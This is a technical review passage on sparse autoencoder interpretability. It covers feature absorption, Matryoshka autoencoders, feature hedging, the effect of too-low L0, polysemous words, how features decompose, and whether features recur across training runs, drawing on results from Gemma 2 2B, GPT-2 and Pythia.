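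In one autoencoder, the main feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the classifier's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature usually did. It therefore added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

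To check that the model used this information, the researchers removed the "short" feature's contribution and measured how strongly the model still favored S over other letters. Removing this feature had a much larger effect than removing any other. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature therefore supplied the model's information about the first letter in this case.

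They counted a token as absorbed if it passed a similar test: the classifier got the letter right, all the main features for that letter were inactive, and one other feature had a clearly dominant effect on the answer. That feature's direction also had to be at least slightly similar to the classifier's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the classifier gets right. It probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features together take the place of the main ones. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The measure works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by layer 18 the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

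### Matryoshka autoencoders

Absorption saves a feature only because the "short" feature is available to supply the missing direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, remove much of this incentive by training one autoencoder to work at several widths. Their main version has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activations without the rest, and so do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

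$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \left\lVert x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of five widths and $b$ is the decoder's fixed offset. I omit a small additional term.

Suppose the S feature is among the first 2,048 features and the "short" feature is not. If the S feature doesn't fire on "short", the smallest reconstruction misses both $f_1$ and $f_2$ and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. The lower error favors an S feature that fires on every S word, so the "short" feature needs to add only what is specific to "short".

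In Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK one. The Matryoshka autoencoder also showed less splitting, with one feature per first letter instead of about three. But its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train. Label scores were about the same for both autoencoders even though their absorption rates differed nearly tenfold, so these scores evidently do not measure absorption well.

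Bussmann and colleagues saw the same improvement in a small model trained on children's stories. A narrow ordinary autoencoder had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In a wider one, the corresponding feature stopped firing on "Lily" because a separate feature fired on that name instead. The Matryoshka autoencoder also had a separate feature for "Lily", but its general feature still fired on the name.

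The nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption between a parent and child feature in the same group, because every reconstruction includes either both or neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

### Sensitivity without a list of concepts

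A complete list of examples is easy to make for first letters, but nobody has one for most features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generate examples by showing a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, without a written label, and asking it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

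A feature might score badly only because the generated passages are poor imitations of its real examples. To test this, annotators compared 102 passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated as indistinguishable from the real examples 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature and 83% of the 24 passages that had activated it. With so few passages, that difference is well within chance. The annotators included at least one of the researchers, but they rated all 16 passages written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. The failures therefore seem to be real gaps in what the features detect.

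Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features. Only 82 of them (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity correlated modestly with label scores (0.24) and hardly at all with firing rate (−0.06), so features in this autoencoder that fired less often were not noticeably less reliable.

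Width made more difference. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope autoencoders with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The trend remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for firing rate. Sensitivity also fell with width for all seven designs they tested from SAEBench. These included Matryoshka autoencoders, so reducing absorption of first letters is not enough to prevent the decline.

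These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues required 15 examples per feature in 2 million tokens, and excluded features that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened to about ten tokens on each side. These two criteria removed 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. The results therefore describe the more common and simpler features, and the sensitivity of the rest is unknown.

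### Concepts that need several features

A feature can also be too broad for a concept, and combining it with others may help. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tests this by requiring several features to be active at once. Each ReLU feature has a flat boundary, so each one added can exclude more inputs that don't belong, and enough of them can enclose a region that no single feature could pick out. But every such region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If examples of other concepts lie between examples of this one, no group of ReLU features can separate the concept perfectly.

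The paper trained autoencoders on image embeddings from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. For the tench, a kind of fish, the best single feature in one ReLU autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.446. Requiring five features together raised the score to 0.768. If recall were perfect both times, precision would have risen from 29% to 62%. The gain was smaller for one-star Yelp reviews, where three features raised F1 from 0.541 to 0.590.

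In very sparse autoencoders, adding features to the group usually lowered F1, because the features covered different parts of the concept and few examples activated all of them. One would expect this when a concept has been split across features, in which case a reader should accept an input that activates any of them. Of the 15 image and text concepts, 13 had their best ReLU score with several features, but 12 had their best score overall with a single TopK feature. Competition between TopK features already provides some of the boundaries that additional ReLU features would add.

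### Human categories and the model's own

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests whether the full set of active features reflects human categories, even if individual features do not. It uses data from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical various items are of a category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The paper puts each word into the sentence "This is a …" and records which features are active on the word. It measures the similarity of two words by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on either. If two words each activate 60 features and share 30, their similarity is 30/90, or 0.33.

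The paper then grouped words by similarity and compared the groups with the human categories. Feature sets partly recovered the categories, but in many settings their best result was below that of the model's ordinary word embeddings. Within categories, similarities between feature sets had almost no correlation with human ratings of typicality. These similarities agreed more closely with those between the model's activation vectors.

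The typicality result is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular, because the model's activations do not reflect human typicality well either, and training an autoencoder to reconstruct them would not be expected to add it. The weaker recovery of categories is more relevant, though part of the loss may come from the measure, which treats a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one.

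A second experiment compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". If features simply listed an object's properties, adding "yellow" should add features and leave those for "shovel" active. Instead, the features active on the noun changed far more than the small change in meaning would suggest. Autoencoders trained on artificial data could behave like a list of properties, so the problem is not inherent in the method. However, a TopK autoencoder has a fixed number of active features, so it has to drop some whenever it adds others.

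These mismatches may arise because the model has coherent categories of its own, a possibility that Barez and colleagues pointed out. *A Geometric View* gives examples from 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, it found the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. That feature closely matched the letter in 5% of cases. The one for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests a category more like "B near the start". People can understand that category, but a test for first letters would count these tokens as errors.

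The paper similarly suggests that absorption can be an overlap between two of the model's own categories. In one autoencoder, the main S feature missed 682 tokens that begin with S, and a feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them. But the "st" feature also fired on "estanding", which does not begin with S. Across the autoencoders, about half the tokens that activated absorbing features began with some other letter, so these features were not simply narrower versions of the letter features.

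This reply is plausible, but it could excuse any failure to match a human concept, because any set of inputs could be called a category that people have yet to name. It needs independent evidence that the model uses the proposed category. For the word "short", the evidence suggests that the model does not. The autoencoder's feature made an exception for "short", but a single direction in the model's activations identified it as an S word along with the others, and the model relied on that direction when it named the letter.

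## Features that still mix several concepts

A feature that doesn't match a human concept may mix several concepts, or it may match a single category that the model uses but people have not named. Researchers can tell these cases apart in artificial data, because they choose the true features and can measure how much of each one a learned direction contains. Autoencoders trained on such data often mix true features while still reconstructing the data well. Mixing is harder to confirm in language models, where some results that look like mixing have other explanations.

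### Accurate reconstruction from the wrong directions

In their study of frozen autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues also trained ordinary autoencoders on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 true features as random directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature occurred independently of the others, and an average of 20 were present at once. The autoencoders had the correct width of 3,200 and the correct L0 of 20, so they could have given every true feature its own unit.

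When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Only three true features matched a BatchTopK decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none, yet these three designs each explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to about one in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

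In the second version, reconstruction can be good because a few true features account for most of the activity. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all occurrences, and so roughly 55% of the variance. If an autoencoder gets only these features right, its thousands of other units have to explain just 16 more percentage points. Almost all the features that the autoencoders recovered were among the most common, which the recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues also covers.

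This does not explain the version with equal frequencies, where overlap between directions probably matters more. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to an arbitrary vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. If an autoencoder can choose 20 directions for each input, it can build a fair approximation in many ways, even if none of the directions is a true feature. But the data did contain enough information to identify the true features, since TopK found nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of active features leaves fewer other solutions for training to settle on.

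Every activation vector in this experiment is a sum of true features, so a learned direction that is not close to any one of them must combine several. The true features are independent, so this is the clearest evidence that autoencoders can mix unrelated features. However, the experiment examines only decoder directions, and a unit with a mixed direction could still fire mainly on one true feature.

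Independent, random features are also a poor model of language, where properties tend to occur together and specific ones imply general ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding such structure would only make the features harder to recover. They also attribute TopK's success to the simple setup, because on Gemma 2 2B the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive with the trained version as they were for the other designs.

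### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Autoencoders for language models probably have far fewer units than there are true features, since even very wide ones seem to miss some. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an autoencoder with too few units mixes correlated features, even if their directions are perpendicular, which they call hedging.

Suppose that $f_1$ is the direction for music and $f_2$ the direction for jazz, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Music is present without jazz on 30% of inputs, both are present on 10%, and neither is present on the rest. The autoencoder has a single unit, which uses the same direction for encoding and decoding:

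$$u = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

The unit reconstructs $x$ as $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (u \cdot x)^2$. This is $\sin^2\theta$ for music without jazz and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ for jazz, so the average error is

$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A pure music unit ($\theta = 0$) has an average error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when the unit is tilted about 17 degrees toward jazz, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.96 to music and 0.29 to jazz. This tilt raises the error on non-jazz music from 0 to 0.08 but lowers the error on jazz from 1 to 0.45.

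The tilted unit fires on exactly the same inputs as a pure music unit, so a label test based only on whether the unit is active would miss the mixing. The tilted unit activates more strongly on jazz (1.25) than on other music (0.96), which could be one reason why a feature's strong and weak activations can differ in meaning. A sparsity penalty would not prevent the tilt. With an L1 weight of 0.1, the tilt raises the penalty by only about 0.001 and lowers the error by 0.030.

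Hedging can combine related properties in one unit, but it can also produce stranger combinations. Chanin and colleagues found that when two features tend not to occur together, the unit for one includes a negative amount of the other. Raising the L1 penalty does not remove the negative part, because the negative part does not make the unit fire more often. If the features tend to occur together but each can appear alone, including a positive amount of the other feature does make the unit fire more often, so a strong enough penalty can keep that feature out.

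An autoencoder with a unit for each feature learned both of these correlated pairs correctly. But in a strict hierarchy, such as music and jazz, adding a second unit leads to absorption, where the music unit stops firing on jazz. Widening the dictionary can therefore replace hedging with absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders do the reverse, because their small inner dictionaries reduce absorption but are narrow enough to cause hedging.

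Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a language model by training autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, adding 64 features to each, and continuing training. If an old feature had been hedging, a new feature should take over the part that did not belong, and the old feature's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how much of the change in the old directions lay in the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. The result was much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still above zero at 65,536 features. It may not reflect hedging alone, because an old direction could also change when a new feature takes over part of a coherent category.

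### Too few active features

Features can also mix when the dictionary is wide enough but L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular true features, of which two are present on average. One of the five tends to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with five units and an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another autoencoder started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away, and the units for the other four features each took on part of the feature that tends to occur with them.

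In a larger test with 50 true features, an average of 11 were present at once. At an L0 of 5, every unit mixed several features, and the autoencoder's squared error was 2.73. A dictionary of the true features, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Most papers on new designs compare autoencoders by their error at a given L0, which here would have favoured the wrong dictionary. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

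Lowering L0 from 11 to 5 in this test also lowered the units' average firing rate from 22% to 10%, so the units became both narrower and more mixed. An L0 that was too high did less damage. At an L0 of 18, many units were still correct. An autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the true features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many of its errors.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. The paper proposes estimating it from the average similarity between decoder directions, which should rise when features contain components of one another. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse probing also worked best at the L0 the method selected, and the paper concludes that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. The agreement with probing supports the method, but only indirectly, because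 features can be useful for classification without being true features.

### Synthetic data with correlation and hierarchy

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one artificial dataset. The dataset has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a more specific feature can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent never occur together. Feature occurrences are also correlated, and some features are much more frequent than others.

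The directions overlap less than in the test with 3,200 features. A typical true feature has a cosine similarity of 0.15 to its nearest neighbour, compared with roughly 0.36 in that test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much as these do. If they are right, the earlier test exaggerated the problem of overlap, though it also left out other difficulties.

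Each autoencoder had 4,096 features, and each feature was scored as a detector of the true feature closest to its direction. A Matryoshka autoencoder had the best average F1, about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common true features. A simple linear readout can therefore recover information that the autoencoders don't fully extract. The activations in this dataset are weighted sums of directions, so the shortfall can't be due to true features that aren't directions.

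Some of the shortfall may not come from mixing, because a unit with the right direction can still have a poorly placed threshold. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, the autoencoders explained more variance while their F1 fell slightly, which is what hedging would produce. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed most accurately but matched the true features poorly. As the true directions overlapped more, these autoencoders reconstructed more accurately but learned worse features.

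The ranking of designs is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same dataset with 20 active features, and Matryoshka did worst. The average similarity between a true feature and the nearest learned direction was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK, a design Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested. The two studies used different training settings and slightly different measures, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. All four designs did better with 100 active features than with 20. The true number is 34, so this fits the finding that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high.

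Synthetic data can show that an autoencoder fails under known conditions, but not how often it fails this way in a language model. The frequency depends on how many true features the language model has and how they are correlated, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess both.

### Words with more than one sense

Researchers can use ambiguous words to look for unrelated meanings in a single feature of a real model. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs and different senses in the rest, such as "space" for astronauts and the "space" between someone's teeth. They checked whether the same feature had the highest activation on the word in both sentences.

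With public autoencoders for three models, the results were:

| Model | Same top feature when the sense is the same | Same top feature when the senses differ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

The top feature in GPT-2 small depends partly on the word's sense. In the other two models, the gap of four percentage points could be due to chance, given 556 pairs of each kind.

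This does not show that the features mix unrelated meanings. If the strongest feature on "space" responds to the word itself, it has a simple and accurate label, and weaker features could still distinguish the two senses. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the active features instead. They found that the full sets of feature activations differed more between senses than the model's own activation vectors did. But they compared only pairs with different senses, so the sets might differ just as much when the sense is the same.

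Some features do separate the senses of a word. In one autoencoder, the top feature for "space" in the context of astronauts promoted words such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the top feature for "space" meaning a gap between teeth promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

They also reported that ReLU autoencoders did better on this test than JumpReLU and TopK ones, but this is weak evidence about autoencoders in normal use, because the ReLU autoencoder had 531 active features per token and the main JumpReLU version had 729, in a model with only 768 dimensions. In the fourth layer, that JumpReLU version had an F1 of 0.667, the same score as an autoencoder whose top feature never changed between the two sentences. Such an autoencoder would be right on every pair with the same sense and wrong on every other pair.

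### Features made of other features

A feature can have one clear meaning and still combine several concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first, which had 49,152 features from GPT-2 small. The second autoencoder rebuilt each feature's direction from an average of four pieces, out of a set of 2,304, so each piece appears in about 85 features on average.

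A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check whether such decompositions generally made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's pieces and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The wrong options were random features, so identifying the right topic was usually enough to answer correctly.

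The pieces resembled features that smaller autoencoders learn directly from the model, so the features they came from may be combinations, like the "red circle" features in the toy models. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary wide enough to have a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one active feature per input, while one with six separate colour and shape features needs two. A wider dictionary can therefore make features narrower by combining concepts as well as by splitting them.

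Wider dictionaries also learn features that are not combinations. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, so they captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Adding features that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstructions worse, because the autoencoder then represented the same information twice.

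The Einstein feature combines several related properties, and the label "Albert Einstein" is still accurate. It is less clear whether these components are more fundamental than the feature itself. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the unexplained variance could be specific to Einstein. A model could also have a dedicated direction for Einstein that lies close to its directions for scientists and Germans because the concepts are related. Researchers would have to change the components inside the model and observe the effects to show that the model computes with them, since decomposing the direction does not show this.

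### Different features from different starting points

The random weights an autoencoder starts from affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained nine TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. To compare two autoencoders, they paired the features of one with those of the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

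Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Wider dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK ones did. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of features recurred in smaller L1 autoencoders for GPT-2.

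One possible explanation is that the model has more true features than a dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different selection. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be absent from all eight of the others, but about 35% were. Some features must therefore recur much more reliably than others, and each run must have a large group of features that no other run found.

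Some of the remaining features may be noise or mixtures, since the reliable ones also tend to have better labels, but others are coherent. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in another run responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the two features had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its high score, so it doesn't show how common such features are.

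A feature's failure to recur across runs is not evidence that it mixes unrelated meanings. If a feature is coherent but appears in only one run, the autoencoder more likely learned one of several workable ways to divide up the activations. A label can still describe that feature accurately, even though another run might have divided the same activations differently.
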